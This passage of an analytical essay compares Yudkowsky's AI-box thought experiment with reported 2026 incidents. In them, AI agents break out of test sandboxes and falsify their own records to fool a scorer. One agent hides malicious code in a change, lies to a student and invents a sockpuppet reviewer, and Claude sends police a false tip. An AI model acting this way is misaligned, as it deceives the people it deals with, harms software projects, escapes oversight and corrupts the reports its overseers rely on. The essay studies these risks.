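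In the OpenAI case, the agents' main target was a program, and none of the investigators' core findings involves the agents persuading a person. The agents did falsify parts of their own records in about 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated. The alterations were small and meant for the scorer, but a human keeper would read the same records to judge whether an agent could be trusted. In one of Anthropic's cases, an automated malware scanner ran the software that got Claude into a company's systems, so Claude did not have to persuade an employee.

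At AISI an agent did try to persuade people, and it argued most with Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old computer science student in Texas who was looking for small software projects to help with. In one project, the agent had proposed a change with malicious code hidden in it. Demir noticed the code and posted a warning. The agent replied that the change was harmless, then posed as a second user, an engineer in Germany, who said she had checked the code and found nothing wrong.

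Demir told Reuters (2026) that the replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone". He also said he had taken the agent for a human because it was "clearly lying" and he hadn't thought an AI could lie to real developers. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), he then ran the code in his own isolated environment and asked Claude to help him evaluate it. He concluded that he had been right and stood by his warning, and the project's owner rejected the change.

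So the agent deceived Demir about what it was and made him doubt something he had seen, but it persuaded neither him nor the owner. AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

Demir recovered by breaking off the argument, going away, testing the claim and getting a second opinion, all of which Yudkowsky's AI-box protocol denies to the gatekeeper. The second opinion even came from a model made by the same company as his opponent. If he had been forced to settle the matter within the conversation, with the agent supplying the test results, he might have apologised and withdrawn the warning. This supports Alexei's suspicion that much of the AI player's success comes from being able to make up evidence.

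Anthropic's review *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) adds some other cases, a few of them on American government websites. Claude had worked around restrictions on data, exploited a software flaw and submitted a form it should have left alone. The company judged these cases much less serious than the break-ins and said they had minimal effect.

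Only the incident with the form involved people. Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on random web pages when it landed on one about an unsolved killing. It wrote to the police that it recalled seeing somebody "matching the description" nearby, though the page contained no description. Philadelphia police said that the message had gone into their spam and that nobody had investigated it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). It is hard to see what the model could have gained from inventing a sighting, and it seems to have filled in the form simply because it was there.

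An AI had already got a person's help by lying, in a much tamer setting. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it described a test by ARC Evals, now METR, in which the model needed a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit to solve a picture puzzle of the kind websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. A researcher was operating the browser and steering the model, so the model wasn't acting on its own. But the test did show that the unwitting helper is the easiest part of Yudkowsky's 2006 pathway to believe, at least when the favour is small and the helper has no reason to suspect anything.

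Successful deception is harder to discover than failed deception, so the known cases could understate the problem. AISI noticed its agent only because unusual data was leaving its network. The Philadelphia police heard about the false tip more than two months after Claude sent it, and Anthropic didn't find a January break-in until August. On the other hand, the transcripts usually record the AI's side of a conversation whether or not the other person was fooled, and Anthropic's search of 481 million of them found no further break-in as serious as the four. That makes it unlikely that many similar cases remain hidden at Anthropic, but it isn't evidence about companies that haven't searched.

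### The 2002 picture and the 2026 cases

In 2002, Yudkowsky's doubters trusted people to keep the AI in, while Yudkowsky thought the human was the weak point. Both sides mostly took the hardware for granted. In 2026, the people who faced an AI's arguments at AISI resisted them, but the technical barriers failed at OpenAI and turned out never to have been closed at Anthropic. Armstrong was probably right that people knew how to contain an AI physically, but nobody had put these agents in his bunker, because the tests needed large numbers of ordinary networked computers. A cautious design also gives no protection if a company and its contractor misunderstand each other about the network connection.

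Yudkowsky had conceded that a box might hold an AI less intelligent than a human. The agents of 2026 are better than most people at hacking, worse at some other things, and well short of superintelligence. Some of them escaped anyway, which weakens the general case for relying on a box and makes his pessimism about boxing look justified. The escapes lend little support to his particular argument, which was about persuasion.

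The gatekeeper is the part of the thought experiment that fits these cases worst. No AI in these cases asked a keeper to release it, and no keeper sat at a terminal weighing its arguments. Companies had already made the important decisions about access in meetings, contracts and default settings, without input from the model. Even the agents at OpenAI, which did break through barriers, don't seem to have sought escape for its own sake. Fortune (2026) quoted a critic who objected to the phrase "going rogue" for this reason and said that the agents in Anthropic's case "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do".

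That is half right. People had told the agents to solve a hacking problem, and the agents tried to solve it. But nobody at AISI had told Mythos 5 to invent a German engineer. The institute writes that deception "emerged as a by-product of pursuing the task", and until recently it had regarded that kind of behaviour as largely theoretical. This bears out Dan Fabulich's 1998 prediction that a confined AI would try to influence the humans. An AI with a goal, a blocked path and access to people treated the people as a way round, though nobody had suggested it. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) accepts that the actions affected real people and organisations. It is unclear how far the model knew they were real, because AISI found signs in its reasoning that it believed they were and signs that it believed they were not.

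Colin Hales's doubt that a boxed AI could know enough about people looks weaker now, because language models learn about people before they go into the sandbox. The agent at AISI, for example, planned to use a second opinion from an apparently independent reviewer to be more persuasive, and to time the two accounts' comments so that they wouldn't look coordinated.

Unlike the AI in the game, the agent also targeted people who weren't its keepers. Demir and the project's owner had never heard of the test, hadn't promised to keep anything in, and didn't know they were talking to an AI. They are closer to Vinge's masters, who free the prisoner by taking what looks like good advice, and to the hired helper in the 2006 pathway than to Russell and McFadzean. Yudkowsky's 2023 version of the escape, in which the AI uses a security hole instead of persuading a keeper, is closer to what happened in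 the summer of 2026 than his games are.

The change of target makes persuasion harder to defend against. A company can choose its gatekeepers carefully, train them, pay them and require two of them to agree, but it can't do that for every volunteer who maintains free software. AISI admitted that in several cases the margin had been narrow and had depended on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". In the most serious case, a student who happened to be looking for something to put on his résumé provided that vigilance.
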